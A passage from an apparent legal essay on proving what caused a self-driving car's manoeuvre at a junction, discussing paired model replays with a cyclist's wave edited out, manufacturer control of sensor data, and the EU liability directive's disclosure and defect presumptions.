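A paired replay of the scene would be better evidence. An expert would run the same model on the recorded images, then again with the wave edited out. If the car entered the junction in 90 of 100 replays with the wave and in 2 of 100 without it, the wave almost certainly caused the manoeuvre. Further pairs could show what the model treats as authority, at least in this scene.

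This requires the original sensor data, the exact version of the model and any text it had retrieved. The manufacturer holds all three and may overwrite them within weeks. At the *Benavides* trial, there were suggestions that Tesla had deleted crash data that its cars would otherwise keep. The EU directive gives companies a reason to preserve evidence, because courts presume that a product is defective if the company fails to disclose evidence about it. The same presumption applies if the company sold the product without a legally required means of logging its operation.

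It is less clear whether a court could order the replay itself. According to the directive's introduction, disclosure can include new documents that the defendant compiles from available evidence. Running the model on edited images goes further because it produces new evidence. A court could instead give an independent expert confidential access to the model. If the court did neither, the cyclist would have to rely on the presumption, and she could win compensation without anyone learning which rule the car had followed.
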